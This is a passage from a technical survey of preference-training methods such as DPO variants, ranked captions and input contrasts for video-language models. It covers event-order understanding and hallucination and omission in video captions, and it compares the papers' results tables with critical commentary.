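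The questions ask for a description, a yes or no, a choice among options, or the correct order as a list of numbers. There are 26,167 preference pairs, about half of them about event order. In 30% of the pairs, two answers are compared for the same video, and the other 70% compare two videos for the same answer.

MixDPO, the training objective, adds a loss for each kind of pair. In the notation of the first section, it is

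$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}_m}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoPO}}$$

The first term of MixDPO is ordinary DPO. The second is mDPO's conditional term, with a generated video in place of the cropped image. Poppi and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.7$. MixDPO has no anchored term, so it does not penalise a drop in the probability of the correct answer.

A model can't satisfy the second term by detecting a damaged input, because the same generator made both videos and neither is damaged. In the order pairs, the two contain the same clips, so any flaw in a clip appears in both videos.

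### Gains on order and on hallucination tests

Poppi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes and tested it on questions held out from CounterVid and on four existing benchmarks. VidHalluc uses real videos, and they report results for its questions about the order of events. VideoHallu contains short questions about synthetic videos. For the SFT row, they trained the model on the real clips' captions, and for the row below it, they used only the pairs in which the answers differ.

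| Accuracy (%), Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Order as a list | Order, yes or no | VidHalluc (order) | EventHallusion | VideoHallucer | VideoHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.5 | 57.8 | 82.7 | 70.1 | 54.1 | 38.2 |
| SFT on real captions | 14.9 | 55.9 | 82.7 | 66.7 | 53.9 | 39.0 |
| DPO on differing answers | 37.1 | 67.4 | 87.8 | 72.7 | 55.1 | 39.8 |
| MixDPO | 43.8 | 72.7 | 90.5 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 39.3 |

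The first two columns show large gains, but the test videos came from the same generator as the training data. Some of the improvement probably comes from practice with an unusual answer format. With four actions, as in the published examples, random guessing would get the list right 4.2% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.6% before training and 16.7% after MixDPO. Its low starting score suggests that it had trouble with the format as well as the order. SFT on the correct lists would have separated the effect of format practice from the rest of the improvement, but SFT on captions gives the model no practice with lists.

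VidHalluc is better evidence because its videos are real and it directly tests order. MixDPO raised the 7B model's score on it by 7.8 points, compared with 5.1 for DPO on differing answers alone. The smaller model's score rose only from 78.5% to 80.0% with either kind of preference training, while SFT on real captions raised it to 81.5%.

On the other three tests, the gains are between one and five points across the two model sizes, and the second term of the loss adds little. On EventHallusion, ordinary DPO does as well as MixDPO at both sizes. On the 7B model, DPO on text preferences is slightly better than MixDPO on two of the four existing tests, although Poppi and colleagues write that it is consistently worse.

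The input-side contrast seems to help with event order, adding 6.7 points on lists, 5.3 on yes-or-no questions and 2.7 on VidHalluc. However, if the ordinary DPO run used only the text pairs in CounterVid, it had about 7,850 pairs against MixDPO's 26,167, so more training might explain part of the difference.

General ability hardly changed, with the Video-MME score going from 61.4% to 61.5%. On TempCompass, the score for matching a video to a caption rose from 76.2% to 80.2%, but this was only 0.6 points higher than SFT on real captions, which reached 79.6%.

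### Corrupted captions or generated videos

The two methods differ most in how much compute they need. Generating the CounterVid pairs took about 3,000 GPU-hours, or seven GPU-minutes per pair. On the three A100 GPUs that Poppi and colleagues mention, that is six weeks of continuous running, in addition to the calls to Claude. TEMPLE generates only text, using the model to be trained and about two thousand videos. Li and colleagues don't report how much compute it took to make the data, but DPO itself took four hours on eight H800 GPUs.

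TEMPLE also trains on real videos, which are one to three minutes long and have real scene transitions. CounterVid joins three-second clips that all begin with the same frame, so the scene resets at every join. If someone closes a laptop in the first clip, it is open again at the start of the second. Events in one clip therefore have no effect on the next, whereas in real footage such effects are often the best evidence of what came first. Poppi and colleagues list longer and more complex sequences as future work.

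CounterVid gives a model fewer ways to lower its loss without learning event order. A TEMPLE summary written from one or two captions is probably much shorter than one written from sixteen, so a model can lower its loss on many pairs by writing longer summaries. CounterVid's second term rules this out because it compares the same answer across two different videos.

Its text pairs are more open to a language shortcut. The correct order of actions is always the order in which Claude listed them, so if Claude tends to list actions in a natural sequence, a model can prefer the correct answer just because it sounds more natural.

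Some of CounterVid's labels are also wrong. Four evaluators reviewed 244 held-out examples and judged 68% good. In about 13% the label was wrong, in 12% the difference was unclear, and in 7% the picture was too poor to judge. For the list questions, only 63% were good. The training pairs come from the same pipeline, so perhaps one in eight trains the model towards the wrong answer. Reversing the captions always gives a sequence known to be wrong, except when there is only one group, but the model may still write a summary that hides the error.

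Nobody has run the two methods side by side. Both groups tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Video-MME and TempCompass, where the results differed little from those of the same group's SFT run. The largest difference was TEMPLE's gain of 1.65 points on TempCompass's captioning task, and all the others were below one point. TEMPLE looks best on Vinoground, where CounterVid has no result, and CounterVid looks best on VidHalluc, where TEMPLE has none. TimeWarp, another synthetic dataset, also aims to make models rely on what happens in the video. *Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs* (2025) reports that training on TimeWarp's preference pairs improved scores on seven benchmarks.

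### Testing order with the background held fixed

A proper comparison of such methods needs a test in which two videos differ only in the order of events. Vinoground comes close, but real videos of opposite events usually differ in other ways too. Water freezing and ice melting, for example, happen in different sorts of places, so a model may be able to pick the right caption from the background alone. To build a test of order, *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026) had three annotators check all 500 Vinoground pairs and remove those whose two videos showed different people, objects or settings. They kept 60 of the 83 pairs about viewpoint.

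Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, generate the videos instead. Their pipeline, PairFlow, starts with a three-sentence story by GPT-4.1. An image model draws the opening picture, an editing model changes the key part, and a video generator turns each sentence into a five-second clip. Each clip begins with the last frame of the one before, so the story continues without a jump. The benchmark, VidPair-Halluc, has 1,000 pairs of 15-second videos and 11,523 questions. A third of the benchmark concerns time.

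To test order, a program reverses the whole video, both the frames within each clip and the sequence of clips. The original and reversed videos contain exactly the same frames, so a model that ignores order will tend to give the same answer for both. If the question is about what came first, that answer must be wrong for one of them. One of the benchmark's measures gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for both videos, so giving the same answer twice gets no credit on these questions.

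Zhang and colleagues had already pointed out a drawback of reversal in TempCompass, some of whose videos also run backwards. In such videos, people walk backwards and spilled water returns to the glass, and models do much better on them than on natural videos. In VidPair-Halluc, a model could use the odd movement as a hint that a video has been altered.

Playing PairFlow's clips forwards in a different order, as CounterVid does, would remove the hint, but only the altered video would then jump at the cuts, because the clips join smoothly only in their original order. CounterVid's clips jump at every join in both versions, which is less natural but doesn't reveal which version was altered.

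People reviewed the PairFlow clips, pairs and questions and removed the faulty ones, whereas CounterVid used Claude for this step. Human review is becoming less necessary, as reviewers accepted about 63% of clips from Wan2.1 at the first attempt and about 83% from Wan2.2, the version in CounterVid.

On the yes-or-no questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best combined score of the 15 models tested, at 49.2%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 41.7% and people 74.3%. These scores combine questions about order with questions about objects and actions, so they don't isolate event order. The human score suggests that some questions are unclear even to people. Huang and colleagues did not test a model trained with TEMPLE or MixDPO, though the reversed pairs would be a suitable test for both. If such a model improved on those pairs but not on Vinoground, it might only have learned to recognise a video running backwards.

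## Hallucination and omission in video captions: multi-round DPO and ranked captions

TEMPLE uses captions to teach event order. Other methods aim to improve the captions themselves by reducing hallucination and omission (leaving out an event that is in the recording).

A caption may omit an event because it fell between the sampled frames, because the model takes no sound as input, or because the model learned to write short captions from short references. Hallucination often comes from the language prior when the frames are unclear, and SFT can make it worse if the reference captions mention details that the sampled frames don't show.

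Reducing hallucination can increase omission, and vice versa, because a longer caption covers more events but also makes more claims that could be false. On a test described below, VideoLLaMA 2 had a hallucination rate of only 8.9% because its captions were very short, but it missed 56.8% of the events. Qwen2.5-Omni missed only 26.3% but had a hallucination rate of 21.7%. A model may therefore learn to write less if training penalises only false statements, or to guess if training rewards only coverage.

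### Counting atomic events

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning*, added the two errors together and used the sum to choose preference pairs. Their model, video-SALMONN 2, has 7 billion parameters and takes both frames and sound as input. The group's revised paper, *video-SALMONN 2*, followed in June 2025 with a different starting model and different training videos. In the revised version, making a pair takes four steps:

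1. GPT-4o splits a video's reference caption into atomic events, which are short statements about a single action, sound or piece of on-screen text.
2. The model in training writes two captions of the video, with enough randomness for them to differ.
3. GPT-3.5 compares each caption with the list. It counts the events that are missing, the events that the caption describes incorrectly, and the events that appear only in the caption.
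4. The caption with fewer errors becomes the chosen response. A program discards the pair if the two are too close.

The missing rate is the number of missing events divided by $N$, the number of events in the reference. The hallucination rate does the same for incorrect and invented events together. The total error rate is their sum:

$$E=\frac{n_{\mathrm{missing}}+n_{\mathrm{incorrect}}+n_{\mathrm{invented}}}{N}$$

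Suppose the reference contains ten events. One caption misses three and invents one, so its total error is 30% + 10% = 40%. Another misses one and invents four, which gives 10% + 40% = 50%. The first caption becomes the chosen response, although it omits more.

This measure gives every event the same weight. In the published list for a video about a whale shark, the website name in the corner of the screen counts as much as the shark, and background music counts twice, once when it starts and once when it continues. The measure also has no separate count for events in the wrong order. Because no reference lists everything, a true detail missing from the reference counts as a hallucination, much as it could count against an answer in LLaVA-Hound-DPO.

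The formula adds an error for an invented event but does little to discourage guessing about real ones. Describing a listed event incorrectly counts as one error, and so does omitting it, provided the judge doesn't also count the wrongly described event as missing. If a model can't identify what the man in the video picked up, guessing an object therefore scores no worse than leaving the event out.

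### Training in rounds

In ordinary DPO, the pairs and the reference model stay fixed. As training goes on, the model stops writing captions like those in the pairs, and the group found that it stopped improving after about 1,000 updates. They therefore trained in six rounds, a method they call multi-round DPO. Before each round, the current model writes a new pair of captions for each of about 13,000 videos. Three things distinguish this from simply running DPO six times:

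- The model from the end of one round becomes the reference model for the next, so all log-ratios start again from zero.
- Training changes only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). After each round, the program merges these weights into the language model and adds a new set.
- The loss includes an SFT term on the reference captions, which the group calls guided DPO.

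$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{gt}}\mid x)$$

Here $y_{\mathrm{gt}}$ is the reference caption of a randomly chosen training video, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. TPO's SFT term uses the chosen response instead. (Both versions of the paper print a plus sign before the SFT term, which would make the reference captions less likely. They also describe the term as cross-entropy learning, which requires a minus.)

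To form a pair in the first round, the chosen caption's total error must be at least 5 percentage points lower than the rejected one's. The minimum rises to 20 points in the second round and 23 from the third onwards. For a video with 34 events, 23 points is about eight events. The two captions in the example above are 10 points apart, so they would form a pair only in the first round. A large gap protects against noise in GPT-3.5's counts, but later rounds therefore don't teach the model to correct small errors.

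Updating the reference model every round can also let the model drift far from where it began, because DPO penalises drift only from the current reference. In the 2024 experiments, Tang and colleagues counted captions with unnatural wording, such as stray headings in the middle of the text. They found none in the first two rounds, between 0.9% and 2.9% in the next four, and 12.0% in the seventh. Ordinary DPO, without the SFT term, broke down sooner. After five rounds, one caption mixed English with Chinese characters and garbled timestamps. The error rates sometimes remained good while the wording deteriorated, so counting events doesn't detect this problem.

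In 2024, Tang and colleagues' remedy was "rebirth tuning". They used the model from the sixth round to caption a large collection of videos, then filtered out the unnatural captions, which left 180,000. They went back to the model as it was before SFT and DPO and fine-tuned it on these captions. This brought the share of unnatural captions back to zero, and one more round of DPO produced the final model. The 2025 recipe doesn't use rebirth tuning. Its last round adds question-answering examples, because training on captions alone had slightly weakened the model's ability to answer questions.

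### Error rates before and after

The test set has 483 videos of 30 to 60 seconds with captions written by people. *video-SALMONN 2* gives these results:

| Error rates (%) | Takes sound | Missing | Hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 17.0 | 14.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 21.8 | 16.5 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | no | 21.9 | 17.4 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | yes | 26.3 | 21.7 | 48.1 |
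| Starting model | no | 23.3 | 27.4 | 50.7 |
| After the first round | yes | 13.8 | 19.9 | 33.7 |
| Final model | yes | 10.0 | 12.9 | 22.9 |

Hallucination and omission both fell by more than half, so reducing one doesn't have to increase the other. The paper shows results for the rounds between the first and the last only in a graph.

Preference training did not produce all of this improvement. The starting model takes no audio input, and the 2025 paper doesn't report an error rate for the model after SFT, when it could already use audio. On average, 6.1 of a video's 34.2 events (about 18%) are speech or other sounds. GPT-4o's missing rate of 17.0% could therefore come almost entirely from these events, because it received no audio. The final model's hallucination rate is only 1.3 points lower than GPT-4o's.

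The 2024 paper does report the SFT stage. Total error was 59.7% for that version's starting model, 53.6% after SFT with sound, and 13.7% at the end. Most of the improvement came after SFT, but the later stages include rebirth tuning, which is itself a form of SFT, as well as seven rounds of DPO. They also repaired damage from the first SFT stage, which had raised the share of repeated text from 11.8% to 36.0%. In the final model it was 1.4%. (The totals in the two papers are not a measure of progress between them, because the starting models and the training data differ.)

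Neither paper tests SFT on the chosen captions alone. The closest evidence comes from the first round of the 2025 experiments, which varied $\lambda$, the weight on the SFT term. Total error was 32.3% with no SFT term, 33.7% at the usual weight of 0.1 and 39.7% at 10. The model improved less as the loss became more like SFT on the references, which suggests that the comparison between captions produced most of the improvement in that round. From the second round onwards, however, guided DPO did better than DPO without the SFT term.

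Question answering did not always improve along with the captions. From the starting model to the final one, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.0% on MLVU and from 83.6% to 83.0% on NeXT-QA, but rose from 62.9% to 67.4% on Video-MME, where sound helps answer some questions.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-3.5 both selected the training pairs and scored the test, as ChatGPT did in LLaVA-Hound-DPO. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, selected the first round's pairs instead and GPT-3.5 still scored the test, total error was again 33.7%. This suggests that the first round's result did not depend on GPT-3.5 having both roles, but a model is more likely to have adapted to its judge by the sixth round.

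Human annotators also compared 180 pairs of captions from four models, and the group turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The final model was rated 1,115, GPT-4o 976, Gemini 964 and the starting model 945. Ranking the models by total error gives the same order. The final model's lead of 139 points over GPT-4o corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons between the two. But the other three models are within 31 points of one another, while their error rates range from 31% to 51%. The ratings may not have settled, since every model started at 1,000 and each comparison moved a rating by at most eight points. Still, the annotators' choices support the final model's lead much better than they support using error rates to measure how far apart the models are.

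In another check, GPT-4o answered the Video-MME questions from captions alone. It was right 65.9% of the time with video-SALMONN 2's captions, 64.3% with its own and 55.0% with Qwen2.5-VL's. This is good evidence of coverage but weaker evidence about false details, because the questions would not touch on most of them.

The judge's event list can also be wrong. For the 2024 training set, GPT-4o wrote the reference captions from frames, speech transcripts and descriptions of the sound, and people corrected about 1,500 of the 13,000. If a reference caption included an event that wasn't in the video, a caption that correctly left it out was marked as missing it. The test set is less prone to this error because people wrote its captions and corrected its event lists. GPT-3.5's counts still varied enough that Tang and colleagues ran it seven times on each test caption and used the median.

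### AVC-DPO and Tarsier2

*AVC-DPO* generates both the chosen and rejected captions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using different prompts, so it needs no reference captions or event lists. The chosen caption responds to a request for detail about either space (layout, objects, lighting) or time (movement and the progress of events), while the rejected caption responds to a general request for a description. DPO training then pairs both captions with the general request, so the model learns to give the detail without being asked for it.

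One model was trained on 711 spatial pairs and another on 1,280 temporal pairs. Both were tested on VDC, in which a language model tries to answer questions about a video from its caption.

| VDC accuracy (%) | Camera | Short caption | Background | Main object | Detailed caption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.5 | 36.7 | 45.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 43.9 |
| with temporal pairs | 50.4 | 39.0 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 47.7 |
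| with spatial pairs | 52.7 | 39.8 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 53.3 | 51.1 |

(The paper's text gives the spatial model's average as 54.0%, but the mean of the five scores is 51.1%.) The model trained on the spatial pairs scored higher in every column, including the camera column, where pairs about movement seemed likely to help most. The two sets therefore didn't teach separate skills. Both may have taught the model mainly to write more, and the spatial prompt may have produced more detail.

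Prompting the model for spatial detail at test time, with no training, raised the background score from 45.2% to 49.2%. DPO raised it to 54.7%, so the prompt alone accounts for a little under half of the gain. There is no comparison with SFT on the chosen captions, which might have closed more of the gap.

The spatial model's captions average 680 tokens, even when the request is for a single sentence. VDC favours long captions because they answer more questions, and an invented detail lowers the score only if a question concerns it. The results are evidence of fewer omissions, but the paper does not measure hallucination separately. In *video-SALMONN 2*, by contrast, each invented detail counts against a caption.

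Tarsier2 (2025), another captioning model, also applies DPO after SFT, using automatically generated pairs. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind mDPO) tested a related model, Tarsier2-Recap-7B, on descriptions of limb movements, giving points for correct details and deducting points for false ones. It earned 25.0 points and lost 2.9, with captions averaging 128 words, while Qwen3-32B earned 33.8 and lost 9.3, with captions averaging 675 words. The scoring was more lenient for Tarsier2-Recap-7B, which doesn't organise its captions by camera shot, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO. Still, Tarsier2-Recap-7B clearly makes few false claims partly because its captions contain fewer claims overall.

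### Ranking several captions

A preference pair records only which of two captions is better. For a video of a dog playing with a toy, "a cat playing with a toy" is wrong, but "a cat playing with a child" is worse. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) train on sequences of captions ordered by accuracy.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet first writes a detailed caption from the video and human annotations. A program then picks a type of error, and Claude changes one detail to introduce it. Repeating this on each new caption produces a chain in which every caption keeps the earlier errors and adds one more. The captions stay about the same length and keep the same structure, so a model can't easily use either to rank them. The correct order is also clear, whereas two captions sampled from a model may each contain errors the other doesn't.

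The loss replaces the Bradley–Terry model of a single choice with the Plackett–Luce model of a full ranking. For captions $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from best to worst, the probability of the correct ranking is

$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_n\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\rho(y_i\mid x)\big)}{\sum_{j=i}^{n}\exp\big(\beta\,\rho(y_j\mid x)\big)}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With two captions it is ordinary DPO.

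Suppose three captions, from best to worst, have implicit rewards of 0.6, 0 and −0.6. The best caption comes first with probability 0.54, and the middle one then beats the worst with probability 0.65. Multiplying these gives the ranking a probability of 0.35 and a loss of 1.05. If the two faulty captions swap rewards, the loss rises to 1.65, whereas a loss that only separates the best caption from the others would stay the same.

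Blume and colleagues trained two small models, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They compared ranking against three alternatives: SFT on the best caption, DPO on the top two captions of each chain, and MPO, which contrasts the best caption with all the others but ignores their order. The preference losses included a small SFT term; without it, the models' ability to write collapsed. One of the tests, ARGUS, scores hallucination and omission separately, and lower scores are better.

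| ARGUS costs | PerceptionLM, hallucination | PerceptionLM, omission | Qwen2.5-VL, hallucination | Qwen2.5-VL, omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.679 | 0.895 | 0.664 | 0.820 |
| SFT | 0.712 | 0.875 | 0.703 | 0.786 |
| DPO | 0.570 | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.786 |
| MPO | 0.572 | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.772 |
| Ranking | 0.562 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.772 |

SFT on detailed captions reduced omission but increased hallucination in both models. With PerceptionLM, DPO reduced both errors well below their SFT levels, so the faulty captions were useful. With Qwen2.5-VL, DPO removed only about half of the hallucination that SFT had added. The untrained model still hallucinated least because its captions were short.

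Ranking did best among the trained models, but it never led DPO by more than 0.02. MPO came close to ranking and matched its omission cost on Qwen2.5-VL. Using more captions from each chain may therefore matter as much as knowing their order.

Human evaluators preferred the ranking model's captions to DPO's in 56 of 100 comparisons, and to MPO's in 53. Differences this small could easily occur by chance in samples of that size. The ranking model won 61% and 60% of comparisons against DPO and MPO models trained on captions with errors added in the ordinary way instead of on chains. These results are better evidence for the method as a whole than for the ranking loss.

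### Grading errors by severity

The chains count errors but don't say how bad each one is. Wang and colleagues, whose loss an earlier section mentioned in connection with timestamps, assign each rejected caption a severity, $\Delta S$. It is 0.5 for leaving out whether a hand is the left or the right, 1 for omitting an action, 1.5 for swapping left and right, and 2 for inventing an action. The loss is

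$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GM}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,(1+\alpha\,\Delta S)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w\mid x)-\rho(y_l\mid x)]-\gamma\,\Delta S\big)$$

with $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$. Take a pair with a margin of 0.5, for which ordinary DPO gives a loss of 0.47. If the rejected caption omits an action, the loss is now 0.61. If it invents one, the loss is 0.77, and training pushes harder to widen the gap.

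Their test uses a similar scale. A correct detail earns 1 point, an omission 0, and a false statement −0.5 or −1. Describing a movement wrongly therefore scores lower than leaving it out, which removes the incentive to guess. Atomic-event counting does not remove that incentive.

The training set has 125,000 caption pairs. Experts had checked the chosen captions, and each rejected caption is an edited version with one type of error in one camera shot. Ten people tried to tell the edited captions from the originals without seeing the videos, and they were right 49.6% of the time. A model is therefore unlikely to learn to separate them by writing style alone, though it might notice patterns that people don't.

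In the table, the score is the points earned minus the deductions, on a scale where a perfect caption gets 100.

| Qwen3-8B | Points earned | Deductions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 6.1 | 19.6 |
| SFT | 29.9 | 8.8 | 21.1 |
| DPO | 28.9 | 9.2 | 19.7 |
| Graded preferences | 30.5 | 7.5 | 23.1 |

Ordinary DPO did worse than SFT here, even though all the preference runs also included an SFT term on the chosen captions. DPO was better at reporting consecutive actions, scoring 19.8 points against 15.2, but on the main test it earned fewer points than SFT and lost slightly more points for false claims. Wang and colleagues ran each method three times with different random seeds, and the gaps between the scores are much larger than the variation between runs. Their grades are also fairly trustworthy, since the judge they checked agreed with human experts on more than 95%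 of items.

Graded preferences reduced the hallucination rate by a fifth compared with DPO. But deductions rose from 6.1 to 7.5 compared with the untrained model. Deductions also rose for the other two trained models. On LLaVA-2-8B, they rose from 1.2 to 6.4 as the average caption grew from 605 to 1,405 words. The trained models' captions contain more correct details and also more false ones, with a better balance between the two.

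The severity grades may not be responsible for the improvement. On Qwen3-8B, the larger margins alone raised DPO's score by 0.4 points and the extra weight alone by 0.3, while the two together raised it by 3.4. Using the same fixed margin and weight for every pair might also help, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separating these effects would take further controls.

### Does the vision encoder need training?

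Most preference training leaves the vision encoder frozen. Blume and colleagues conclude that their approach requires training the encoder too, and that DPO does more than adjust the probabilities a language model assigns to words. This is plausible because distinguishing captions that differ in one small detail may require visual information that a frozen encoder's vectors don't preserve.

The evidence is one experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on one dataset. Claude scored the captions from 1 to 10.

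| Blume and colleagues, score out of 10 | Relevance | Descriptiveness | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, encoder frozen | 7.31 | 7.24 | 7.64 |
| SFT, encoder trained | 7.34 | 7.25 | 7.62 |
| DPO, encoder frozen | 7.33 | 7.23 | 7.61 |
| DPO, encoder trained | 7.35 | 7.25 | 7.60 |
| Ranking, encoder frozen | 7.34 | 7.25 | 7.64 |
| Ranking, encoder trained | 7.46 | 7.40 | 7.75 |

With the encoder frozen, the three methods are practically equal. Training the encoder adds 0.11 to 0.15 to the ranking model's scores and almost nothing to the others, so ranking's small lead over the simpler methods depends on that training. Before any training, the model scored 6.74 for relevance, so SFT with a frozen encoder accounts for most of the improvement.

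Even that lead is hard to explain by fine visual detail. The DPO run used the top two captions of each chain, which differ by a single error and should be the hardest to tell apart, yet DPO gained nothing from training the encoder. Perhaps ranking makes better use of 1,000 updates because each chain supplies several comparisons. A longer DPO run would test this, as would repeating the experiment on PerceptionLM, where preference training had a larger effect.

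Other results show that preference training can improve captions without changing the encoder. *AVC-DPO* and video-SALMONN 2 both kept it frozen, as did Wang and colleagues in a task that depends on telling a left hand from a right. None of them tried training it, so they may have missed a further gain. Blume and colleagues' experiment is a good reason to compare frozen and trained encoders, but it doesn't show that captioning methods with frozen encoders are ineffective.

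### A captioner from October 2026

Researchers still train new captioning models with SFT followed by DPO. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset*, needed captions for 100,000 short clips with sound, which average nearly nine seconds and five camera shots. For about 10,000 clips, Gemini 3.1 described the whole clip, Doubao Seed 1.8 Pro described each shot, and Gemini checked the descriptions of sound. A language model then merged the results into one dense caption per clip. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni on these captions, applied DPO, and used the resulting model to caption the full collection.

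The captions serve as training data for other models, so their errors spread. Zhao and colleagues list their dependence on the captions' coverage and accuracy as a limitation. False statements do more harm here than omissions because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they teach the next model wrong links between video and text, while omissions leave the training data incomplete. That is a reason to penalise false statements more heavily than omissions, which a plain count of atomic events doesn't do.

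## Contrasting the video itself: VistaDPO and PaMi-VDPO

The captioning methods compare two descriptions of the same video. VistaDPO and PaMi-VDPO, both from April 2025, keep the description and change the video, so they contrast inputs, like the conditional term in mDPO. VistaDPO uses these video contrasts alongside ordinary preference pairs, while PaMi-VDPO uses only the video contrasts and so needs no rejected responses.

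### Three levels of contrast

In LLaVA-Hound-DPO, only the responses in a pair differ. *VistaDPO* adds three terms in which the chosen response stays the same and the model receives either a better or a worse input.

| Level | Better input | Worse input |
|---|---|---|
| Whole video | The video | An unrelated video from the same training batch |
| Time span | The segment relevant to the question | A segment that has nothing to do with it |
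| Object region | A keyframe relevant to the question | The same frame with the key object masked |

Each term has the same form as mDPO's conditional term, with these inputs in place of the true and altered images. (The paper's formula puts the rejected response after the worse video, which would change two things at once. Its opening diagram and its list of the term's inputs both keep the chosen response, so this is probably a misprint.)

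In one published example, the question is what a woman does after opening a bottle, and the answer is that she takes a sip. That answer should be more likely given this video than an unrelated one, more likely given the seconds around the sip than another part of the video, and more likely given a frame with the bottle than the same frame with the bottle masked.

As the formulas are written, the time-span and object terms give the model only the segment or single frame that an annotator has already located. They therefore train the model to recognise an event or object, and only indirectly to find it in a longer video.

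Two further terms compare responses. One is ordinary DPO with two rejected responses, one related to the video but wrong, and one unrelated to it. The loss averages their log-ratios, with a weight of 0.7 on the related response and 0.3 on the unrelated one, so the model can lower the loss by making only the unrelated response less likely. The average is −3 if both log-ratios are −3, but also if the related response stays at 0 and the unrelated one falls to −10. In the second case, the model has learned nothing about the harder error. Putting each rejected response in its own pair would avoid this problem.

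The last term works token by token. As printed, it rewards the model for moving its token probabilities away from the reference model's along the rejected response. Any movement counts, even one that makes the rejected tokens more likely, and the reward has no upper limit. The full loss gives this term a small weight:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{response}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{video}}+0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{span}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{object}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{token}}$$

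### The annotated pairs

The time-span and object terms require information about when and where the evidence appears, so the team built VistaDPO-7k, a dataset of 7,200 questions about 3,878 videos. The videos and original questions come from 14 existing datasets. GPT-4 rephrased each correct answer and wrote the two rejected ones. In one example, the question is what a person poured into a container, and the chosen answer is juice. The related rejected answer is the contents of a bag that appears in the video, and the unrelated one is that the person covered the container with an umbrella.

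PhD students then marked the keyframes, drew boxes around the objects and recorded the times. Two students annotated each video independently, and the team discarded samples on which the two disagreed. This is much stricter than the checks on LLaVA-Hound's captions.

About 44% of the questions concern actions or change over time. Only 200 of the 7,200 are about the sequence of events, so the dataset provides little training on event order.

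### VistaDPO against the LLaVA-Hound recipe

The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Video-LLaVA and PLLaVA. In the table, "both" is the share of VideoHallucer question pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly. The question-answering column averages MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA, TGIF-QA and ActivityNet-QA, and the captioning column averages five ratings, each out of 5.

| *VistaDPO* | VideoHallucer: present (%) | VideoHallucer: absent (%) | VideoHallucer: both (%) | EventHallusion: yes or no (%) | EventHallusion: descriptions (%) | Question answering (%) | Captioning |
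|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 | 56.1 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-Hound method | 83.4 | 43.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 9.5 | 63.3 | 2.7 |
| VistaDPO | 98.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 67.2 | 12.1 | 72.8 | 3.1 |
| PLLaVA | 75.1 | 55.5 | 38.1 | 60.6 | 6.1 | 68.1 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-Hound method | 69.3 | 58.1 | 36.2 | 45.7 | 9.8 | 72.5 | 2.9 |
| VistaDPO | 82.5 | 72.1 | 57.8 | 68.9 | 12.7 | 77.5 | 3.2 |

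Video-LLaVA originally answered "yes" to almost every question, including those about things that weren't there. A model can improve on those questions just by answering "no" more often, and the LLaVA-Hound version seems to have done some of that, since it lost 12 points on questions about things that were present. VistaDPO improved on both kinds of question, which is much better evidence that the model is using the video.

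On one of EventHallusion's three groups of yes-or-no questions, Video-LLaVA's score fell from 57.5% to 15.5% with LLaVA-Hound. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have strongly favoured one answer. The paper's text also attributes weaker descriptions on EventHallusion to LLaVA-Hound, but its table shows they improved on both models.

The comparison on Video-LLaVA doesn't hold the base model constant. The row for the LLaVA-Hound method has exactly the scores that Zhang and colleagues published for LLaVA-Hound-DPO on MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA. That model had also trained on a large set of video captions and questions before DPO. Any tendency in how it answers yes-or-no questions may come from that earlier training rather than from its preference pairs.

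VistaDPO also made over six times as many training updates as Zhang and colleagues did, on less than half as many examples. Both groups trained for three passes at the same learning rate, but Zhang and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs, which gave about 420 updates. VistaDPO used batches of 8 on its 7,200 questions, which gives 2,700.

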